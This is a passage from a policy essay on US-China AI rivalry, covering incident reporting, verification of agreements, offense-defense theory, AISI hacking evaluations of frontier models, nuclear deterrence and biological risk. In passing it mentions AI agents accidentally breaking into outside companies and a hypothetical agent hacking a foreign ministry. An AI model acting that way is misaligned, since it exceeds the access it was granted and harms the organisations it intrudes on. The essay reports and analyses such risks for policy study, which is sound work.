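When the agent belongs to a company, the American government can blame the company, investigate it and apologise without admitting to an attack. International law generally holds a state responsible for what its own agencies do, even when they exceed their orders, but not for the acts of a company that it did not direct or control. A government that ran the programme itself would have nobody else to blame. It could say that the agent had acted on its own, but rivals might not believe it, because a government caught spying would have good reason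 to say the same.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents fall into two groups, accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The identity and possible motives of the AI agent's owner can help indicate which has happened. A commercial laboratory has little obvious reason to break into a Chinese ministry, but an American national security project has several.

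A merger could still help the American government find out about an accident sooner. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Fist and colleagues. That may be too slow. If an agent accidentally shut down a hospital, an example another Brookings researcher gave VOA, Chinese leaders might have to decide how to respond before Washington knew an American company was involved.

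A national programme could in principle inform its government within minutes. The government might not then tell China, because admitting the accident might reveal what the agent could do. A strict law requiring private companies to report such incidents within hours would inform the government almost as quickly and give China more reason to believe that the incident was an accident.

### What governments and companies have agreed

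The United States and China have been negotiating over AI since September, and the results are some evidence of how much it helps to have few parties. The two sides had been discussing a system for reporting AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Later in September, during President Xi's visit to the United States, they agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its announcement gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share (InfoCom, 2026).

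Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in the talks with China, said in November that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The agreement Bessent described appears in no written statement from the talks,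 according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. The two governments had scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

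An agreement needs at least two parties, and the United States and China agreed on a channel and a dialogue within days of discussing them. But nothing they have announced limits what either can build. The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 accepted no such limit either, so the number of parties doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he explains that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Merging the American laboratories would not change that belief unless it lengthened the lead so much that China gave up. Trump has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

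Companies have done no better at binding themselves. The White House accord is voluntary, so Washington can't use it to promise Beijing that the signatories will do anything. To offer a limit on training, American negotiators would first need a law that bound the companies or a single programme that had absorbed them. This is the best diplomatic argument for a merger, though a law would disrupt the industry less.

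Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggest how a government might act on the industry's calls for a slower pace. The government would define in advance how much automation of AI research was likely to create severe risks. Once companies passed that threshold, it would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm.

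They also say that no measure should systematically disadvantage more cautious companies or countries. To meet that standard, an American limit would need either a similar Chinese limit or a lead long enough to absorb the delay. Fist and colleagues recommend preparing for international cooperation and extending the lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. These aims can conflict: a longer lead gives Washington more to offer, but China may respond to the effort to extend it by racing, and the bargain that Stafford and Trager model can fail when the gap is too large.

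### What verification would need

How much a government would have to see depends on what its rival has promised.

| Promise | What the other side needs to check | Likely effect of merging one country's developers |
|---|---|---|
| To report serious accidents | Whether the government learns of them in time and passes them on | Faster reports, but less reason to believe that an accident was one |
| To limit computing power for training | How many advanced chips exist, where they are and how much energy they use | Fewer owners to check, but fewer independent records |
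| To avoid certain kinds of research | What the chips are running | Harder if the same programme does secret military work |
| To keep humans in military decisions | How commanders use AI in practice | Little or none |

Limits on computing power are probably the easiest to check. Barnett and Scher note that frontier training currently needs many thousands of advanced chips, which makes large projects visible, though they warn that this could change. Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and looking for the energy use that large-scale development requires.

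Inspections of declared sites would be more effective if there were fewer of them. Suppose a country declares 20 data centres and inspectors can visit four a year at random. If one data centre is breaking the rules, they have a 20% chance of visiting it that year. If the country declares only four, they can visit them all. But a merger between developers puts their data centres under one owner without necessarily closing any, and a government that meant to cheat would use a site it hadn't declared.

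Inspectors would therefore have to account for the chips themselves. If a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can count them to within 5%, as many as 50,000 could go missing unnoticed, which might be enough for a serious secret project. Inspectors would have fewer sets of records to check if the chips had a single owner. But when four companies own the chips, their investors, lenders and competitors also keep track of what they have. If the state owned them all, fewer people outside the government could contradict its figures.

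Checking what the chips were doing would be harder still, because inspectors would again need to see the secrets that put AI in the dead zone. Barnett and Scher list as an open problem how governments could monitor known computing power to make sure nobody uses it to break a halt. Fist and colleagues want the American government to speed up work on verification technology so that states that distrust each other could make agreements. Such tools would have to confirm that a developer was obeying a rule without revealing how its model worked. They would matter more for a secret state programme than for a company whose products anyone can test.

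Counting chips could not verify the understanding that Bessent described in November, because a commander could keep an officer in the chain of decision and still give him two seconds to approve the machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. To verify the understanding, each side would have to see how the other's forces trained and fought, and merging AI laboratories would not make either army more willing to show that.

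## How the balance between attack and defence affects conflict

A government can tolerate some secrecy about a rival's forces if those forces couldn't conquer it. Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that agreements become harder to check when conquest is easy, which is also when checking matters most. A state that cheats can then turn a small hidden advantage into a large gain, so its rivals demand closer inspection. But leaked secrets also become more dangerous, so each side wants to show inspectors less.

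Van Evera gives ten ways in which he expects easy conquest to lead to war. Aggressors have more to gain from attacking, and peaceful states want wider borders because their current ones are hard to defend. States also arm faster because they need more forces to offset a rival's, and they need those forces ready at the start of a war that may be decided in its first weeks. Because rivals hide their strength, each state also prepares for the worst case.

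Easy conquest also makes striking first more attractive. Suppose a state has half as many forces as its rival, and a surprise attack would reverse that ratio. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, the surprise attack gains the state little, because it still could not conquer its rival. If an attacker needs only one and a half times as many, the rival could conquer the state before the surprise attack, but the state could conquer the rival afterwards.

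James Fearon argues that easy conquest could instead make states more careful, because war would carry a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers in history who reasoned that way.

### Ways of measuring the balance

Van Evera says attacking is almost never easier than defending, so he uses "offence dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual. He suggests measuring the balance by the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources, or by how large an advantage in resources the aggressor would need for a given chance of success.

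Other scholars compare spending, as Jervis did. Sean Lynn-Jones gives the example of an attacker that must spend $3 million to defeat a defender that has spent $1 million, which makes the balance 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this definition implicitly assumes the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so that if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann avoid this assumption by measuring the ratio for the forces the defender has actually deployed.

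### Van Evera's three tests

Van Evera's main test covers the European great powers since 1789. He rates each period by whether conditions favoured attackers or defenders, and by which side leaders at the time believed had the advantage. His ratings combine military conditions with diplomatic ones, such as whether other states were likely to help a victim of attack.

| Period | Diplomacy favoured | Overall balance favoured | Leaders thought the balance favoured | War among great powers |
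|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Neither | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Attackers | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
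| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war follows the real balance between attack and defence loosely and the perceived balance very closely. But his estimates of the two differ in only one period, 1890 to 1918, so the claim that perception matters more rests heavily on the First World War. Historians still disagree about how many German commanders expected a short war in 1914. If few did, the warfare of that period would need a different explanation.

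He also finds that Prussia, later Germany, started more major wars than any other power, and that it had the least defensible borders and the most tempting opportunities. Britain and the United States, protected by the sea, joined several European wars but started none, except that Britain was partly to blame for the Crimean War.

His second test is ancient China. Before about 550 BCE, chariots and border forts favoured defenders, and a code of conduct limited war to certain seasons. Mass infantry and better siege engines then made conquest easier. War became almost constant, and the number of independent states fell from two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven in the late fifth and one in the late third.

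The United States, the third case, has been unusually secure and has fought other great powers only three times in two centuries, while Britain, France, Russia and Germany averaged five. Van Evera calls the European test fairly strong and the other two weak. Little is known about ancient Chinese politics, and democracy or the lack of powerful neighbours might explain American behaviour just as well.

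All the European ratings are his own estimates, and he made them knowing which periods had been peaceful. His broader point about fear is still plausible. By his count, aggressors have overrun modern great powers eight times, and in six of those cases the victim had provoked the attack, usually because it exaggerated the threats it faced. A government that overestimates what a rival's AI could do to it might provoke an attack in the same way.

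### Alliances and the number of states

Many writers treat the balance as a matter of weapons. Van Evera also includes alliances, because conquest is harder when an aggressor must fight its victim's allies too. In his table, war was rare only in the three periods when diplomacy favoured defenders.

The opposition a country faced could change within a decade. In 1866, Prussia defeated Austria while Britain, France and Russia stayed neutral. In 1875, Britain and Russia warned Germany that they would not allow another attack on France, and Germany did not attack. The change was due more to Britain's renewed interest in the continent than to any new weapon.

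Fewer independent states can mean fewer potential allies against an aggressor, but the strength of those states also matters. When Austria-Hungary broke up in 1918, Europe lost a state that would have resisted German expansion, and the several smaller states that replaced it tended to side with Germany.

An invented example separates the two effects. An aggressor with a strength of 3 attacks a victim with a strength of 1, and needs at least 1.5 times its opponents' combined strength to win. Four neutral states, each with a strength of 1, independently have a 70% chance of helping the victim. The victim survives if at least two of them help.

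| Neutral states | Chance that the victim survives |
|---|---|
| Four, each with a strength of 1 | 92% |
| Two, each with a strength of 2, after mergers | 91% |
| One with a strength of 4, after further mergers | 70% |
| Two, each with a strength of 1, because the others have dropped out | 49% |

Mergers do little harm here until everything depends on one government's decision. Losing states altogether is much worse. (Real governments don't decide independently. Some wait for others to act first, which lowers the chance of rescue, and some join only because an ally has.)

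Merging the American AI laboratories would not remove any state from this calculation. It could still weaken resistance to the United States if other countries came to rely on the American programme for their defence, because they would be reluctant to oppose their supplier. The same reliance might help the United States organise resistance to China.

More confidence in defence doesn't always help. In the late 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated how well Germany could attack. This made them less likely to rush into war, but also less worried about German expansion, and they failed to combine against it.

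### Is the theory too vague to test?

Jack Levy surveyed the history of the balance in 1984 and concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theoretical work. Scholars still disagree about what it means. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, list definitions based on the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs and the relative cost of each side's forces. Scholars also disagree about whether the balance applies to a single campaign or a whole war, and to two particular states or every state in a region.

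Whether a weapon favours attack or defence can depend on how the balance is defined. A cheap, accurate missile might count as offensive by its characteristics, yet make territory harder to take if defenders use it against advancing tanks.

Defenders of the theory reply that a concept can be hard to measure and still be meaningful. With a definition in terms of cost, researchers at least know what to look for, and two people who accept it can check each other's figures. This reply works better against the charge of vagueness than against the related complaint that the concept covers too much. Van Evera's version includes weapons, military doctrine, geography, the popularity of governments and alliances. With so many factors, a scholar can usually find one that explains why a war broke out.

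Van Evera also risks measuring the cause by its effect. He treats the falling number of Chinese states as a clear measure of the growing power of attack, but those states disappeared largely because others conquered them. His evidence about infantry and siege engines avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who won.

Keir Lieber, a critic of the theory, would count only technology in the balance, as Bressler and colleagues note. He argued in 2000 that the historical record gives the theory little support. The pattern is much weaker in Van Evera's own ratings if diplomacy and beliefs are left out. Van Evera thinks military conditions favoured defenders both from 1871 to 1890 and from 1890 to 1918, yet the first period was peaceful and the second included the First World War. Between 1856 and 1871, deadlier rifles and expanding railways helped defenders, but Prussia still won quick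 victories over Austria and France.

Van Evera can explain these cases by arguing that leaders misread the technology before 1914, and that the neutrality of other powers mattered more than rifles in Bismarck's wars. These explanations are reasonable, but they mean that knowing a period's technology was not enough to predict how much war there would be.

### Does strategy matter more than technology?

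France and Germany both had tanks in 1940. Germany put nearly all of its armour into ten independent divisions that could race ahead of the infantry, while France kept more of its tanks with infantry units. Tanks helped Germany much more than France because of how each army used them. Defenders also learned from experience, and at Kursk in 1943 the Soviet army prepared several lines of defence, so that German tanks that broke through one would face another.

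Some scholars conclude that strategy matters more than technology. The military analyst Stephen Biddle, for instance, applies the balance between attack and defence to particular operations, and thinks the best defences usually have depth, with reserves held back to counterattack. On this view, whether tanks favour attack depends mainly on how armies use them.

Van Evera replies by counting military doctrine as part of the balance. He also gives examples of careless deployments that made attack easier for both sides. In one, Stalin moved most of his army out of strong defensive positions and into newly seized territory between 1939 and 1941. Soviet forces could then attack Germany more easily, but they were also much easier for Germany to attack.

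Another possible reply is to measure the balance by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as they can. Bad strategy then becomes a separate cause of defeat, and the fall of France is weaker evidence about tanks than about French mistakes. This makes the theory clearer but harder to apply in advance, because nobody knows the best way to use a new technology until people have tried it. Armies had used tanks in one world war and still disagreed about how to use them at the start of the next, and they have much less experience of fighting with advanced AI.

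### How growing investment changes the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both sides invest more. For example, if a country builds only half of a border wall, the wall is almost useless because attackers can go through the gap. A complete wall could be very effective, so the second half is worth far more than the first, even though it costs the same.

To describe such cases, they use a contest success function, which gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments. They write it as

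E[S] = F(A, D)

where S is the attacker's success, A is what the attacker invests and D is what the defender invests. The function lets them ask two questions. How well would an attacker do if it invested as much as the defender? And how much would it need to invest to reach a particular level of success? Either answer can change as D grows.

Their software case concerns "zero days", which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for fixing the software don't. If a program has N flaws and a unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the expected number of zero days is

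E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share the defender misses. The "min" means nobody can find more flaws than exist. When both sides invest little, they tend to find different flaws, so extra effort on both sides gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few are left for the attacker to exploit.

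The following simplified version uses ten flaws. Each side has a fixed chance of finding each one, independently of the other, and the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. If both sides find each flaw with probability p, the attacker's chance of having at least one is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Attacker finds each flaw with probability | Defender finds each flaw with probability | Average number of usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
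|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 4.5 | 99.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.5 | 40% |

In the first four rows, improving everyone's tools initially helps the attacker, then the defender. The last two rows show why it matters which side has the better tools.

An advantage in AI could create a security dilemma. Suppose the United States and China rely on similar software and each finds half of the flaws. Either would have a 94% chance of finding a way into the other's systems. If the United States improves its tools until it finds 90% of the flaws, China's chance falls to 40%, but the same tools raise the United States' chance to 99.7%.

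The United States could reassure China somewhat by reporting the flaws it found so that everyone could fix them. But it could then no longer use those flaws as weapons, and China couldn't easily tell whether the United States had kept a few secret. If the United States gave China the tools as well, both sides would find 90% of the flaws and each would have a 61% chance of getting in. That is better for both than the original 94%, but worse for the United States than keeping its advantage.

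A merger could give defenders a programme with more computing power, but it could also leave fewer independent teams looking for flaws. If a system has ten flaws, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one while a single defending team has a 50% chance, the attacker has a 99.7% chance of finding a flaw the team missed and getting in. Four independent teams that each have a 50% chance and share their results would lower this to 44%. A merged programme would have to find about 94% of the flaws to do as well. The four teams would have less of an advantage if they used similar AI tools that missed the same flaws.

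Ten flaws is also a very small number. If a large system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99% of them, the attacker can still expect to find about ten that the defender missed, and will almost certainly find at least one. Both sides would have to find about 99.99% of the flaws to bring the attacker's chance of finding one the defender missed below 10%. Better tools do eventually favour the defender, but perhaps only after they have become extremely good.

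Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their model that nobody introduces new flaws during the contest. But programmers add them all the time, and a defender gains only if it finds them faster than they appear. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once it is discovered, but many organisations are slow to install repairs. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, however, the defender does better than these figures suggest.

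Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that more investment by both sides eventually favours the defender in a model of a land invasion, where a large enough army can cover the whole front. Missile defence can be an exception. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship, the ship fires ten interceptors, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target. On average, two missiles get through. With 100 on each side, 20 get through, which is worse for the ship even though the ratio hasn't changed. More investment would eventually favour the ship only if it could fill the sky with interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is practical.

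AI makes these effects of scale more important because software is easy to copy. A government with enough chips might quickly double the number of AI agents searching for flaws, but it can't double its army overnight.

### Is more defence always better?

Van Evera measures harm by the number of wars, and he expects more of them when conquest is easy. Bressler and colleagues also count the cost of preparing for war and how long wars last. They conclude that states do best when defence has a strong advantage, worse when attack has a very strong advantage, and worst when attack has a moderate one.

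In one model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. While they are at peace, making attack easier always leaves them worse off, because each has to spend more to deter the other. Once attack is easy enough, deterrence fails and they fight. If attack and defence are then nearly balanced, extra arms make a large difference to the outcome, so both states spend heavily and the war is long. If attack is much stronger, extra arms matter less than who attacks first, and the war is likely to be short.

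The simplest version of the model shows why an expensive peace can break down. A state prefers to attack a peaceful neighbour if its chance of winning exceeds

[i/2 + δ(1 − a)] / [i − c + δ(1 + m)]

Each state has resources of 1 a year and spends an amount a of them on arms. The two states share disputed goods worth i. The winner of a war takes all of these goods and the loser's territory, which is worth m a year, but pays a yearly cost of c. The discount factor δ is how much next year counts compared with this one. The winner can stop spending on arms after the first year because it has no rival left.

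With invented values of 0.4 for i, 0.3 for c, 0.5 for m and 0.9 for δ, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of victory is above 70% if both states spend 10% of their resources on arms. If both spend 30%, the threshold falls to 57%. The heavier burden makes peace less valuable, even though neither state has become greedier.

The cost of war can also make the balance irrelevant. With arms spending at 10% and the other values unchanged, an attack is never worthwhile if c is above 0.74, even if victory is certain. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons could meet it, provided both sides can retaliate. So an AI system that made attacks much easier might not make a major war attractive as long as each side's nuclear deterrent survived.

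Bressler and colleagues also discuss ancient China, but focus more on how the fighting ended. The rulers of Qin used better organisation and siege technology to conquer all their rivals in nine years, which left no other Chinese states to arm against. Japan similarly went through more than a century of civil war before its unification and the long peace of the Edo period. For much of these wars, attack may have been strong enough to keep states fighting but too weak for any of them to conquer the rest, which is roughly the worst case in the model.

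This is a qualified argument for having fewer states, but a poor one for reducing their number by force. The model gives the loser a payoff of zero from then on, so a better average payoff would do little to reassure a government that might lose. Bressler and colleagues prefer states to unite by agreement, which avoids the war. They also warn that leaders often overestimate how effective attack will be. Japan expected a quick victory in Korea in 1592, as did Germany in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq in Iran in 1980, but all three wars were long.

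The rule that defence is better therefore doesn't always hold. If attack is already so strong that war is certain, a small shift towards defence could make the war longer and more expensive without preventing it. In the model, the rule does hold for states at peace, such as the United States and China, and every improvement in defence lets them spend less on deterring each other.

The model has only two states, so no third country can come to a victim's aid. A strong advantage for attack looks tolerable in the model because the war is short. With more states, the others might combine against an aggressor that won its first war quickly, and that short war could become the first of several.

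## Whether AI favours attackers, and who gets the capability first

AI could give an aggressor the quick first victory that other countries have most reason to fear. A state with much better AI might shut down a rival's computers, or find and destroy the rival's nuclear missiles before they could be launched. AI could also help people make biological weapons, which a small group might use without a state's support. How far AI favours attackers depends on how much it also helps defenders, and the evidence is uneven. Researchers can test AI hacking directly and have run laboratory studies with novices in biology, but they have to rely on reasoning alone for nuclear war.

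### What hacking tests measure

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two tests it ran on Anthropic's model in April 2026. In the first, the model had to break into separate small systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The second, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and did so in three of ten attempts.

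A month later, a newer version of the same model completed it in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this time was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over two years, the slower rate would make the tasks eight times as long and the faster one about 34 times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

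These estimates are rough. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks can't measure its limit. AISI also restricted how much text the models could process on each task, which makes them look weaker than they are. Progress has continued since. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the tests, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

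In AISI's simulations, the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The results therefore don't measure the balance between attack and defence, and AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading a test without defenders could be. An attack has 32 steps, and a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right. Without defenders, it succeeds 19% of the time. If defenders have a 5% chance of catching it at each step, it succeeds only 4% of the time. AI then improves on both sides, so the model gets each step right 99% of the time and the defenders have a 10% chance of catching it at each step. The model's success rate in the test without defenders would rise from 19% to 72%, even though its success rate against the defended network would fall from 4%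 to 2%.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and no catastrophe followed its launch. Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had not detected attacks by fully autonomous AI, but saw a risk of the advantage shifting towards attackers. The OpenAI agents' break-ins at outside companies in July show that AI can get into some real systems, but not how often it would fail against good defences.

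### Finding flaws and fixing them

The same skills help defenders find flaws before attackers do. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Mythos Preview to search important software. Within about a month they had found more than 10,000 possible serious flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reported that checks had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws by then, and that developers had patched only 97.

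Few of the flaws had been repaired, partly because Anthropic had not yet told the software's maintainers about most of them. Some of the maintainers it had told asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) still finds the low number of repairs odd, and objects that nobody can check the data because Anthropic won't release the details.

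The British government had better results on a smaller scale. Its *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine public bodies used frontier models to search their own published code. They found 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per weakness, not counting staff time. Some of the weaknesses could have let an outsider run programs on government systems. The departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

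They could do this because they controlled the code and already had procedures for repairing it. But the models found possible flaws much faster than people could check them. Better AI may therefore favour attackers where repairs are slow, as with old equipment or software that a few volunteers maintain, and favour defenders who can quickly fix what they find. AI may eventually write and install most repairs itself, which would help the slower defenders more than the faster ones.

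Whether both sides have the capability also matters for war between states. James Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that if two states could both get into each other's military networks, neither could trust a complicated operation to work, which might make both a little less willing to start a war. But if only one could clear intruders out of its own networks while disabling its rival's, it would have a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while.

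### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon argues that AI, from today's models to superintelligence, will not overturn nuclear deterrence. He says that to do so, AI would have to give a state either a first strike that reliably destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon doesn't see how even a superb AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The defender could also add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or choose how to attack by tossing a coin, which no AI could predict.

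Some weapons are designed to get around missile defences. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences couldn't stop. A desperate state might also smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory. Fearon points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find, so a breakthrough in finding them would weaken Fearon's argument the most. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, presents a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the technology would have made a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had completed its first deployment.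 The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows that detection could improve much faster than a navy can replace its submarines. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested to him that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

Missiles on trucks depend on hiding too. AI could help a state find them by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Fearon cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining so much data well enough for a disarming strike may be impossible for any computer, and that decoys can make it harder. Even if Geist is right, an attacker might still find most of the launchers.

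The invented example below shows why finding most of the defender's launchers would not be enough, and why it would still frighten the defender. The defender has 100 launchers with one warhead each. The last column adds a missile defence for the attacker that stops 90% of the warheads the defender still launches.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers that survive, on average | Chance that none survives | Chance that no warhead lands, with missile defence |
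|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | Almost zero | 37% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

Fearon assesses the first strike and missile defence separately, but a state could use them together. In the third row, neither is close to perfect, yet together they give the attacker a 90% chance of escaping retaliation. That still leaves a one in ten chance of losing at least one city, and the attacker couldn't be sure that the true figure was 99% and not 95%. All the calculations assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but an attacker that had misunderstood how the defender hid its submarines might miss all of them.

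The attacker doesn't know the figures, which supports Fearon's view that a planned first strike is unlikely. But the defender doesn't know them either, and has to worry that they are better than its rival admits. Kreps and colleagues' editors warn that fear of such a strike could prompt a preventive attack, even if the strike was technically impossible. Fearon is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

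The defender's precautions can be dangerous too. The defender could build more weapons, keep more of them ready to launch, or hide some near its rival's cities. If the rival found a hidden bomb, it would have good reason to think war was coming. Fearon expects such precautions to restore deterrence, but accepts that they may be costly and create new risks.

If he is right, there is less to gain from racing to AGI. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. Similarly, China could fall far behind in AI and still deter the United States from conquering it. Each country would then need less trust in the other to hold back, because holding back alone would be a setback rather than a catastrophe. A single American programme would make Beijing less confident in its deterrent, because it might assume that Washington had put the country's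 best researchers and most of its chips to work on finding China's nuclear-armed submarines.

Nuclear deterrence protects a country's survival better than it protects disputed territory. Fearon thinks AI that improved missile targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will favour the defence overall in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons can find and hit them.

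### Biological weapons

The most direct evidence on biology is a randomised trial published in February 2026. It tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices with laboratory work, and found no significant difference on its main measure. This counts against the claim that those models could make anybody a competent biologist.

The trial doesn't show that the models made no difference. If AI had doubled the share of novices who succeeded from 5% to 10%, the difference would usually not have been statistically significant in a trial of this size. The models tested are also more than a year old. Later ones may be better at identifying beginners' mistakes, but no comparable trial has tested any from 2026.

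AISI reached a more worrying conclusion in a December 2025 report, which drew on two years of tests of more than 30 frontier systems. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This is compatible with the trial's result, because someone can write a good plan but lack the skill to carry it out. AISI also found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI's help, which is harder to reconcile with the trial. The two studies may have differed in the tasks, support or models they gave novices.

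Defenders against biological weapons start at a disadvantage because a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, while a software company can send out a repair in a day. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, suggest that even a very capable AI might not find a cure for a pathogen that a weaker AI had helped design. Governments may therefore do better to control what a weapon-maker would need, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA, than to rely on better AI.

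Fearon worries more about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about states. States have reasons not to use biological weapons, since the victim can retaliate and a disease may spread to the attacker's own population. A lone fanatic might ignore both risks. This gives the United States and China a common interest in keeping such capabilities away from individuals, just as the United States and the Soviet Union came to want fewer nuclear powers. An agreement would be harder to verify than to reach, because the same models and laboratories are also used to make medicines.

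### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can try to let defenders use a dangerous capability before attackers get it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, a news report on Project Glasswing, those with access included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Developers can also release a model to everyone with safeguards that block hacking. CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, needed such safeguards switched off to measure what the leading American models could do.

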